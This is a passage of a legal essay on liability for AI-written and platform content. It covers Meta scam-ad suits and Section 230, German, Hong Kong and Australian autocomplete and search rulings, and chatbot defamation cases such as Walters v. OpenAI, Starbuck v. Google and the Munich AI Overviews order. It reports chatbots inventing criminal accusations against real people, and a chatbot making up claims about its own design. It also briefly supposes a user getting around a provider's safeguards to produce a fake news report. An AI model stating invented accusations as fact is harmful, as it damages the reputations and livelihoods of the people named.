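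Meta has had mixed results in other cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore held that Section 230 protected it from claims over fraudsters' property advertisements (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In August another federal judge let Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, continue a suit over Facebook advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing cannabis-extract sweets (MediaPost, *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements*, 2026).

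### How the investors' argument defeated their own case

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the *Bouck* investors gained their advantage, Seeborg dismissed their case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). Congress had made federal class actions for securities fraud harder to bring in 1995, and investors had responded by suing under state law instead. SLUSA stopped this by barring large class actions under state law over a misrepresentation made "in connection with the purchase or sale" of certain securities.

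Meta based its argument on the investors' success in March. It argued that if it had helped create the advertisements, the investors were suing over Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy shares. The investors replied that the advertisements never mentioned China Liberal and had only introduced them to the scammers.

Seeborg agreed with Meta. A false statement is sufficiently connected with a purchase if it made a significant difference to the buyer's decision, even if it does not name the share. The investors said they would not have joined the WhatsApp groups, or bought the shares, without the apparent endorsements. In his June order, Seeborg accused them of trying to "have it both ways". SLUSA barred the claims if the statements mattered, and the claims failed anyway if they did not.

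The two *Bouck* rulings are hard to reconcile. In March, the wording Seeborg attributed to Meta was sales talk like that obtained by the Reuters journalist. In June, the important falsehood was the celebrity endorsement. Nothing in his March reasoning suggests that Meta's AI came up with the endorsement, since he imagined a scammer asking for a celebrity. In *Suddeth*, he had treated invented endorsements as the scammers' work alone. A trial might therefore have left Meta protected for the endorsement and responsible only for sales talk that made little difference to anyone. Seeborg followed the investors' theory in treating the whole advertisement as Meta's statement, but the material contribution test calls for separating Meta's contributions from the scammers'.

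He left the investors free to sue again under federal securities law. According to Eric Goldman's blog, they will probably not do so, because such claims are hard to plead and Meta would be hard to hold liable.

On 17 July, in *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, William Orrick, another judge of the same court, followed the June ruling. The plaintiffs had bought shares in two other companies, Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics, after similar advertisements and WhatsApp chats. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the alleged losses at nearly $30 million. Orrick said the claims concerned Meta's role in "creating, optimizing, and targeting" the advertisements. He did not need to separate writing the advertisements from spreading them, because SLUSA barred the claims either way. The investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal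 Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026), but the Ninth Circuit could decide the appeals on securities law without considering who writes AI-generated text.

SLUSA would not stop Holt from suing for libel, and it does not seem to block Forrest, who is suing as an individual over the use of his own likeness. Both can still cite Seeborg's March reasoning, but it does not bind other judges, and it comes from a case he later decided he had no jurisdiction to hear.

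### The dispute over recommendation algorithms

*Suddeth* follows most of the appeal courts that have considered whether a company is responsible for what its algorithms promote. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit protected Facebook although its algorithms had suggested content from the armed group Hamas to users. Crowell & Moring compare such suggestions to a newspaper editor's decisions about where to place a story. The Fourth Circuit also ruled for the company in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit on behalf of the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

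The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a child a video of the "Blackout Challenge", a dare to choke oneself until passing out. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had held earlier that year that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to display because they are a form of expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which shields platforms only from liability for information that others provide.

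Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, argues that this confuses two different areas of law. A platform may have a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts without becoming the author of each one. This is persuasive on the question of authorship, since an anthology can express its editor's taste while every poem remains the poet's. Supporters of *Anderson* can answer that the platform chose to show this video to this child, and that the family is suing over that choice. But it is hard to explain why the choice was harmful without referring to the video's content, which somebody else created. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, Suddeth would have had a much better case, because Meta had selected the audience for every advertisement.

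New York's courts are considering the same dispute after the murder of Black shoppers at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022. Survivors and relatives say social media companies radicalised the teenage gunman by recommending racist and violent posts. A trial judge let the claims go ahead, but in July 2025 an appeal court reversed that decision in *Patterson v. Meta* by three votes to two. Eric Goldman's blog post *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* explains that the majority relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The majority warned that platforms would otherwise face almost unlimited liability for other people's content.

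The plaintiffs took the case to the state's highest court, which scheduled argument for 15 September 2026. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a page about its brief to that court, proposes a rule close to Seeborg's. A platform would keep its protection for recommendations unless it contributed to the illegality in a way that "goes beyond the mere amplification of speech". The Institute would still allow claims against companies over harmful engineering and design decisions.

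Even in the Ninth Circuit, the basis for *Suddeth* is less secure than it looks. On 28 April 2026, three of the court's judges upheld the dismissal of *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit by two women from Myanmar's Rohingya minority who blamed Facebook's algorithms for spreading content that incited violence against their people. Two of the three, Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson, wrote separately to question how far Section 230 should reach. Nelson thought the court had "overread" the statute, and he would return to older ideas of what a publisher does. He would protect some algorithms that Berzon would not, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. The women then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

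### When choosing the audience is unlawful

Even without *Anderson*, a company can lose its protection for spreading a message if its choice of audience is itself unlawful. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeal court allowed a discrimination claim over the algorithms that decided who would see advertisements. The plaintiff said that she had missed some because of legally protected characteristics. Such an advertisement can itself be lawful, since the wrong lies in withholding it from certain people. Roommates.com lost its protection for filtered email alerts for much the same reason. The *Bouck* investors also claimed discrimination, alleging that Meta had targeted them by race or national origin, but Seeborg rejected the claim because they had received the advertisements and nobody had excluded them from anything.

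Libel is different because the words themselves are unlawful. If the provider shows Anna's original accusation to thousands of people, *Suddeth* suggests that she alone remains liable for it, however much business Holt loses. Promoting the review is riskier for the provider if its model has added sentences to it, because each extra reader may then increase the damages.

The provider gets little help from *Suddeth* if its chatbot keeps agreeing with Anna that Holt is a criminal, because the chatbot writes new text in each reply.

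## Search suggestions and comment pages in Germany, Hong Kong and Australia

Software was already producing damaging phrases about people years before chatbots became common. In April 2009 Google added autocomplete to its German search engine. Autocomplete suggests searches while a user is still typing, and an algorithm chooses the suggestions partly by counting other people's searches. The software selects which phrase to show someone who has typed only a name, though the words may come from other users.

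In May 2010 the founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics typed his own name into Google, which suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud). The founder, whom the court calls R.S., said he had no link with Scientology, nobody had investigated him for fraud, and no search result connected him with either. He and his company obtained an interim injunction, and the suggestions disappeared after Google's German representative received it. They then sued for a permanent order, their legal costs and compensation for R.S. Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. On 14 May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, overturned that result.

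### Google's own content, but a duty that starts with notice

The appeal court in Cologne had thought that a suggestion meant only that other people had searched for those words, or that the words appeared together on some web page. Since this was true, the court concluded that R.S. had to put up with it. American trial courts had protected search engines for much the same reason. In *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), the BGH disagreed with the Cologne court because users expect suggestions to be relevant. Google designs the function to be helpful, and users have often found that it is. Someone who sees "fraud" beside R.S.'s name will therefore suppose that he has cheated somebody, even if they don't have a precise crime in mind.

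The BGH attributed this meaning directly to Google. Google's program had analysed the searches, linked the name to the accusation and offered the result to users, and no third party had made that link. The suggestions were therefore Google's "own" content, and the hosting exemption did not apply. *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in Stanford's WILMap database of internet liability rulings, classes Google as a content creator.

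Google was still not liable for every harmful suggestion. Under German law, a victim can obtain an order against anyone who willingly helps to cause an infringement and had the legal power to prevent it, even if that person was not at fault. The BGH limited this rule by requiring the breach of a duty to check. Google had done nothing wrong by building autocomplete, a lawful business activity that was not aimed at anyone's reputation and produced a defamatory phrase only when users' searches supplied the material. At most, it had failed to take adequate precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would have made autocomplete unreasonably hard to run, so the duty normally began when Google learned of a violation, and Google then had to prevent such violations in future. The judges accepted that advance filters might be necessary in some areas, such as child pornography.

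Under the German ruling, a company can be the source of a false statement and still not be liable for it until someone complains. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content, so Google could not shift responsibility to anonymous searchers, whom R.S. had no realistic way of suing. But the court did not treat authorship as enough for liability, which would have made Google liable for each phrase from the moment it appeared.

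The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had broken its duty and whether R.S. was owed compensation, which German law allows only within narrow limits. The Cologne court then held that Google had met its duty over "Betrug" by removing the suggestion quickly, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The case is therefore more useful for judging when a company must stop showing a suggestion than when it must pay compensation.

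### Yeung and Trkulja: arguably a publisher

Courts in Hong Kong and Australia applied the common law of defamation to autocomplete, which requires a claimant to show that the defendant published the statement. Albert Yeung, a Hong Kong entertainment tycoon, found that typing his name into Google brought up "triad" and the names of two criminal gangs, 14K and Sun Yee On. He sued in August 2012 after Google refused to remove the suggestions. Google replied that no human had been involved in producing them, as AFP's *Hong Kong tycoon cleared to sue Google over 'triad' link* (2014) reports.

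On 5 August 2014 Deputy Judge Marlene Ng held that Yeung had a "good arguable case" that Google had published the words, according to Inforrm (2014), a media law blog. She was deciding only whether he could serve his claim on a company outside Hong Kong. A trial would still have to decide whether Google was a publisher and whether it had a defence.

Michael Trkulja won $200,000 from Google in 2012 over search results that linked him with organised crime in Melbourne. That December he asked Google to remove certain images and autocomplete predictions as well, according to Castelan (2018), in *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja*. A search for "melbourne underworld crime", for example, mixed his photograph with those of convicted criminals. When he sued again, Google tried to have the case thrown out before trial and succeeded in Victoria's Court of Appeal, which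 thought the results could not convey the meanings he alleged.

Australia's highest court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2018. As summarised in the High Court of Australia's *Milorad Trkulja (aka Michael Trkulja) v Google LLC* (2018), the judges held that at least some of the results could suggest a link with the underworld. In a passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2018), they also agreed that it was "strongly arguable" that Google's intentional participation made it a publisher. But they criticised the Court of Appeal for going further. That court had ruled that a search company does publish its results, including autocomplete predictions, but will almost always have a defence until someone complains. The High Court judges said this could not be decided before Google had disclosed how its system worked.

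A claimant seeking to cite an actual finding of liability would have to use *Duffy v Google*, a 2015 decision of the Supreme Court of South Australia. Google had left defamatory search suggestions in place after a complaint. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall explains that the court treated the suggestions' continued appearance, once Google's staff knew about them, as the result of human action or inaction and not just of a machine. That reasoning applies only to the period after Google was notified.

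### Who takes part in publishing?

The High Court set out the Australian rule on participation in a case about Facebook comments. Several news companies had posted stories about Dylan Voller, who had been in a juvenile detention centre in the Northern Territory, and he sued them over readers' comments on the posts that he considered defamatory. The companies argued that a publisher must intend to communicate the words in question. In the court below, they had compared themselves to a firm that supplies a newspaper with paper.

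In *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Voller* (2021), a majority of the High Court of Australia rejected this argument and held that anyone who voluntarily participates in communicating defamatory matter to a third person is a publisher, whatever they know about its content. The companies had participated by setting up the pages and inviting comments. The judges relied on *Webb v Bloch*, a 1928 case in which committee members were liable for a solicitor's circular although some of them did not know what was in it. Justices Gageler and Gordon also cited a 1728 case in which an English court convicted a printer's servant whose only job had been to "clap down the press".

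The rule is harsh and the companies' objection is understandable, but Gageler and Gordon defended the rule, reasoning that the law should not protect reputations less as the threats to them multiply. The common law softens the rule with a defence of innocent dissemination. A newsagent or library that distributes someone else's libel escapes liability if it proves that it neither knew of the libel nor was negligent in not knowing. An author or other primary publisher cannot use this defence. The High Court did not decide whether the news companies could use it, or whether the comments were defamatory, because the parties had agreed to have the question of publication answered first.

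A year later the court limited what counts as participation. In 2004 prosecutors charged George Defteros, a Melbourne criminal lawyer, with conspiracy to murder, but they dropped the case in 2005. In 2016 a Google search for his name still led to a newspaper article headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". The trial judge compared Google to a librarian who hands over a book with the page marked, and she awarded Defteros $40,000.

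In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), a majority of the High Court of Australia overturned the award. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson compared Google to someone who tells an enquirer which shop sells a magazine. They reasoned that a link refers to an article without communicating what it says, and that Google had neither encouraged the article nor hosted it. Justice Gageler, also in the majority, acknowledged that the conclusion about links was "by no means incontestable". Justice Keane dissented because Google's system had taken users to the article almost instantly, as Google designed it to.

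The ruling covers bare links only. Kiefel and Gleeson noted that a search result can itself contain defamatory words, though this one did not. Gageler added that a link might amount to publication if the surrounding text entices the reader to click it. He cited a nineteenth-century case about a man who sat pointing at a libellous placard.

The judges also disagreed with the lower courts about notice. The Court of Appeal had held that Google became a publisher seven days after Defteros complained. Kiefel and Gleeson said that whether someone has published depends on what they did, and that a complaint matters only to the defence of innocent dissemination.

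### What Australian parliaments changed

Most of Australia has since changed these rules by statute. In New South Wales, NSW Legislation's *Defamation Act 2005* (2005), as later amended, exempts a search company from liability if it merely provides an automated process with which users generate results, even if it knows the results are defamatory. This covers only results that simply identify a web page by its title, a link, an extract or an image, and it excludes results the company is paid to promote. Michael Sexton, the state's Solicitor-General, said in a passage quoted by Black Bay Lawyers that the exemption would not cover autocomplete either.

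In a speech reproduced by the blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government justified the exemption by saying that search companies have no interest in the content and only give users access to it. This description would be a poor fit for a company whose software wrote the content.

A separate exemption covers services that carry or store other people's material, as long as they do not edit it, promote it, choose who receives it or encourage anyone to publish it. Online intermediaries also have a new defence, which Chambers and Partners describes as complete, if they deal with complaints by removing or blocking the material.

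South Australia has adopted neither the exemptions nor the defence, so *Voller* still applies there in full, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Partial Progress*. Since December 2025, South Australian courts have been able to order an intermediary to block defamatory material even if nobody has sued the intermediary. HWL Ebsworth says the Australian Capital Territory, New South Wales, the Northern Territory, Queensland, Tasmania and Victoria have passed the full reforms.

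### Whose words are a chatbot's, and who conveys them?

The German reasoning on authorship applies more strongly to a chatbot than to autocomplete. R.S. had to persuade the judges that two words side by side amounted to an accusation, but Peter Holt, the builder in the invented example, would not have to do so if a chatbot stated that he was convicted of fraud in 2019. The provider might point to its warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, which were important in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but it could hardly say that it was only reporting what other people have searched for.

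The BGH's reasons for leniency apply less well to chatbots. It excused Google partly because a harmful phrase could arise only from what users had typed. That is true of Anna's own accusation but not of the invented fraud conviction. Checking everything in advance is still difficult, since a chatbot can write far more sentences than a search box can suggest. But many providers already filter outputs, so a German court might now expect more advance checking than the BGH did in 2013.

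An Australian court could treat the provider as a publisher of the review without deciding whose words it contained. A provider that composes a review takes a larger part in it than a newspaper does in a stranger's comment, and it does so voluntarily by running the service, even if no employee reads the text. Anna told the chatbot that the review was for a website, so the provider would struggle to argue that it had taken no part in what readers saw there. Anna is a publisher too once she posts the review. An 1830 textbook that Gageler and Gordon quote in *Voller* comes close to describing a prompt: "if one suggest illegal matter, in order that another may write or print it", both are liable for the publication.

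*Defteros* would help the provider if the chatbot had only given Anna a link to a forum thread about Holt, but less so if it had also urged her to read what he did to a widow in the next town.

The new statutes offer little more protection. A newly worded AI summary is not a "search result" under the New South Wales definition. The storage exemption is for services whose main function is storing users' content, but a chatbot that keeps Anna's note and later uses it to warn another customer also selects the recipient. The definition of an intermediary excludes a statement's author, so the complaints defence may fail for sentences the model made up. The older defence of innocent dissemination has the same weakness, because it protects people who pass on a libel somebody else wrote.

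### Giving notice of words that change

Notifying Google worked for R.S. because the company could block two fixed phrases. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a filter that blocks "Holt" beside "fraud" will miss a sentence saying that Holt went to prison for cheating his customers. A broader filter might stop the chatbot from discussing him at all, or block accurate statements about another Peter Holt.

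In New South Wales, Holt cannot sue until he has sent the publisher a written notice that gives the location of the statement, such as a web address, and explains the serious harm it has caused or is likely to cause. He can do this for Anna's posted review, but a private conversation has no public address, and he may never see it. Even with a copy from Anna, he would find it hard to prove serious harm if she was the only reader, because she already had a very low opinion of him.

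The German duty fits changing outputs better because it covers future violations of the same kind. Holt could tell the provider which claim is false without saying where it will next appear. The provider would then have to take reasonable steps against the claim in any wording, by filtering outputs that mention him or correcting the source the model draws on. A court would have to judge whether those steps were reasonable, which is harder than checking whether a suggestion has disappeared.

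No form of notice helps once an output has done its damage. Autocomplete showed the same phrase to everyone who typed R.S.'s name, so an early complaint protected him from most later readers. The fraud conviction may appear only once, in Anna's conversation. If she repeats it to her neighbours and Holt loses their business, a provider whose duty starts when he complains has not breached it, and Holt would have to claim his losses from Anna.

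## Walters v. OpenAI: accusations the model invented

In May 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist a false accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, an American radio host. The journalist did not believe it. Walters sued OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, in Georgia and lost two years later. The court had a full record of the conversation, so it is unusually easy to see what the user supplied and what the model added.

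### From a link to a false accusation

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which campaigns for gun owners. On 3 May the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, Washington State's attorney general, over his office's investigations of the group. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what he did next. It is one side's account, but it draws on the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony.

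Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, gave only the link and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. His version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and the reply said so and advised him to consult a lawyer. When he entered the link again by itself, he got an apology and a summary of a nonexistent lawsuit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzling its money. Riehl knew immediately that this was wrong. He entered the link a third time and asked "can you read this". The model answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant.

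Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters and then for the whole complaint, and the model produced both. The text, part of which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, accused Walters of taking the foundation's money "for his own benefit" and manipulating its records to hide the theft. Its case number belonged to an unrelated case. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and Riehl knew this because they had been friends for more than a decade. Riehl called the head of the foundation, who told him that none of it had happened, and he published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts word for word and could not reproduce the accusation.

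None of the prompts that led to the accusation mentioned Walters or embezzlement. The link contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", and the model built a plausible lawsuit around them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a leading article by Henderson, Hashimoto and Mark Lemley (2023), describes a similar false accusation against Lemley. An earlier version of ChatGPT stated that a court had found him liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He thinks the model may have linked him with the offence because he writes about trade secrets law. Walters had a comparable connection, as a spokesman for the foundation.

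### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason let the case go ahead in January 2024. Her short ruling, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that were each sufficient by themselves.

The first was defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that in Georgia a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had learned that ChatGPT could not open the link and knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. A notice under the text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", and OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning. The model's training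 data also ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the legal standard gives the reader "time for reflection", so a moment of alarm is not enough. Cason also found no defamatory meaning because Riehl had not believed the output.

Riehl also testified, however, that he had at one point suspected the model had found a different lawsuit against Walters in nonpublic files. OpenAI responded in a footnote that no reasonable user would read a summary of one complaint as an account of another.

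The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. He had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known it was false.

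Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that a court would use to judge it. A better-prepared claimant could still have criticised ChatGPT for telling Riehl that it could not open the link and then, moments later, summarising what the link supposedly contained. An expert might have testified that a careful provider would have prevented this, which is a narrower complaint than objecting to the release of any model that makes mistakes.

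The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that he had suffered no harm, and he had told friends how much publicity the lawsuit was bringing him. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Georgia law sometimes lets a court presume harm, but in this case that would also have required proof of actual malice.

### How the user's knowledge helped the company

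Walters lost partly because of what Riehl knew, although Walters had no part in the conversation. This makes sense because defamation law protects a person's reputation with other people, and Riehl thought no worse of him. But Cason did not blame Riehl for the accusation or divide responsibility between him and OpenAI. Riehl's knowledge meant there was no libel for anyone to be responsible for. The first ground would have been much weaker if a more trusting reader had received the same words.

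OpenAI also emphasised Riehl's persistence, arguing in an earlier filing that he had "continued to push ChatGPT, disregarding its repeated warnings". This is a weak argument that he caused the accusation, because he was pushing for a summary of a real document. It is better evidence of what he knew, because he entered the link again after seeing a reply that ChatGPT could not read it, and so had less reason to trust whatever came next.

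The ruling may matter most for its treatment of disclaimers. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits over chatbot inventions have no future if the usual warnings are enough to defeat them. AEI (2025), a think tank, welcomes Cason's approach because it encourages companies to warn users and invest in reducing errors. A victim would have a better chance of winning against a newspaper that repeated the false statement, but only if somebody repeats it publicly. If a customer reads a chatbot's accusation against a builder and simply hires another one, the first builder has nobody to sue except the AI company.

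A standing disclaimer also appears under both accurate and inaccurate answers, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to treat outputs as fact more readily as models become more accurate, despite any warnings. Riehl was using a 2023 model that had already given him answers he recognized as false, so Cason's picture of a reasonable user may not fit someone whose chatbot has been right for months. Tedone adds that Walters would probably have struggled in England for a different reason. A claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader does not believe the statement.

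### When readers believe the output

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, says its customers did believe what they read. It is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. The company's salespeople noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the state had never sued the company.

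One customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the story was false. Wolf River also alleges that the web pages Google cited did not contain the accusation. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River has evidence of lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. Many of the obstacles Walters faced would therefore not arise. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

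The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is a public figure, but he says he warned Google repeatedly. In December 2023, he publicly complained that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was falsely linking him with a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him and tried to help, but failed. Google's legal department received two more letters from him in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 outputs from the following weeks, which included false accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg.

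In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* and found *Walters* of little help to Google (Adams, 2026). Cason had decided *Walters* on evidence about one reader and the warnings he saw, while Google wanted its case dismissed before anyone had established who read what. Google's disclaimers were not part of Starbuck's complaint, so Adams would not assume that his readers had seen them. Delaware law also does not require a claimant to prove that a reader believed the statement. The letters mattered because they might show that the people responsible at Google knew about the false claims and did nothing. Walters could not make that argument because he had never complained to OpenAI before suing.

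Some of Starbuck's evidence came from the chatbot itself. He says it told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that he could hardly call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on what it said about itself, and suggested that his prompts had been manipulative. Adams called the theory of deliberate design "sensational" but would not rule it out without evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also calls the theory "sensational." The chatbot's statements seem to be very weak evidence, because a model can invent an explanation of its own design just as it can invent a criminal record. Google's internal documents would be much better evidence.

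Adams left the new legal questions about AI undecided (Claims Journal, 2026). The case can now proceed to discovery, where Starbuck must identify people besides himself who received the 22 outputs to show that Google published them to anyone else. He had also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but that case settled in August 2025 without a ruling on liability.

### The German orders

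German courts have moved faster, using interim orders that do not require proof of fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued one against xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok, after Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok answers questions publicly on X, so people who never asked about Campact could read the claim.

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Google over AI Overviews that attributed dubious business practices to two publishing companies, including luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid detection. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content and that Google could not rely on the exemptions for hosts or search engines. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges reasoned that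 the overviews had their own wording and contained claims that appeared in no source. They also thought victims would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews like search results. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the court rejected this argument because the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. This ruling is close to the opposite of the one in *Walters*, though the readers were different. Riehl had the real complaint, whereas people use a search engine because they do not know the answer.

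Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Under the BGH's autocomplete decision, Google normally had to act only after a complaint, but the Munich court held it liable as a direct infringer. The ruling makes it easier to stop a false statement but does not settle when a victim can recover damages. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

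### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's output?

The court did not decide *Walters* under Section 230, and Google did not raise the statute among its three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck*. Baughman (2026) wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* in February that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI outputs. Krista Baughman is one of Starbuck's lawyers, so she has an interest in whether the statute applies. The following month, the judge in *Bouck v. Meta* refused to apply it to advertising text that Meta's AI had allegedly written.

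The argument against protection is that the model composes the words, a view Justice Gorsuch favoured at the 2023 *Gonzalez* hearing. Wolf River's case illustrates this well, because the company says the accusation appeared nowhere on the internet before Google's AI produced it. AI companies may reply that a model only recombines its training text. Baughman reports the law professor Eugene Volokh's answer that people also learn words and patterns from others, and nobody excuses a human libel on that basis. Both warn that the victim of an invented accusation would have nobody but the AI company to sue.

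Ryan (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*. He expects courts to deny protection to AI systems that help create content. But he worries that courts will have to redefine "information content provider" to do so, which could expose ordinary websites to new claims.

The case for Section 230 protection relies on the user's prompt and on training text that other people wrote. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, but she has since changed her mind and told Brown that the law will eventually need a new immunity for content with mixed authorship. The argument is strongest for output such as a summary of a document the user pasted in, because a false statement in the summary may come straight from the document. It is weak for Riehl's second conversation, because neither he nor the foundation's complaint had accused Walters of anything,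 and there is no sign that the training text contained the accusation.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley take a position between these two, arguing that the answer depends on how a system works. They distinguish between systems that only quote existing text, systems that write new sentences, and systems that retrieve documents before answering. A company whose system only quotes has a strong argument that it is passing on someone else's information. Retrieval is harder to classify, because a model can find an accurate page and still misstate it. If Wolf River is right about Google's sources, retrieving them should not protect Google, because its system added the false part when it wrote the answer.

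Even exact quotations can mislead. A system could place an accurate sentence about one Peter Holt's conviction next to an accurate sentence about another Peter Holt's building firm. Placing them together would suggest that they concern the same man, and that suggestion would come from the system. The Munich court's rule about sources would not settle that case, because every word would appear in a source.

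Henderson and colleagues also discuss training with human feedback, in which people's judgments of sample outputs steer the model towards better ones. Such training can reduce false accusations, but it also gives the company more influence over what the model writes. If courts removed protection because of that influence, companies would have a reason to do less of this training, much as websites had a reason not to moderate posts before Section 230. Henderson and colleagues therefore want courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage, and they oppose both general immunity and broad liability. This approach makes sense, but it would be expensive in practice because a judge would need technical evidence about the system before deciding whether a law meant to end weak cases early applies at all.

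In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have avoided these distinctions by excluding generative AI from Section 230. Brown thinks this would be a mistake, even if most providers do not deserve protection, because some companies, especially small ones, might withdraw useful tools.

### Three kinds of prompt

Suppose a neighbour asks a chatbot whether Peter Holt is a reliable builder, and it falsely answers that he was convicted of fraud in 2019. The neighbour supplied only a name and a trade in a neutral question, has no reason to expect an accusation, and may well believe it. Responsibility should rest mainly with the provider, and the neighbour has done nothing wrong by asking. In the United States, Holt would still have to prove fault and damages, but as a private individual he would usually not need to show actual malice. Wolf River's case comes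 closest to testing this situation, but no court has yet decided whether Google is liable.

A leading question is different because the user introduces the accusation. The Munich case involved a version of this, since the searches that produced the false summaries included the word "scam", according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The court still attributed the answers to Google, which seems right for a genuine inquiry. A neighbour who asks whether Holt has ever been convicted of fraud wants to know if it is true, and "no" is an acceptable answer.

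The provider's position improves if the question assumes the accusation, as in "Which court convicted Peter Holt of fraud?" The neighbour already believes that Holt is a criminal, so the output may do less additional damage. But if the model supplies a court and a date, it makes her suspicion look like a matter of record. A judge could reasonably hold the provider responsible for that confirmation and the user for whatever she then tells other people. The way she asked also matters as evidence, because someone who tries twenty wordings until the model accuses Holt has shown that the model can produce the statement, but not that ordinary users are likely to see it. Google's complaint about manipulative prompts in *Starbuck* raises this issue, which Adams left for later.

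In the third prompt, a user who knows that Holt has no criminal record asks for a realistic news report of his conviction. The report does not mislead her, so under Cason's reasoning about Riehl it would not be defamatory when she reads it. The harm begins when she posts it, and most of the responsibility should then be hers. The provider's case is stronger if she had to get around its safeguards. None of the AI defamation rulings discussed here involved a request like this, so it is unclear how much liability the provider would share for the posted report.

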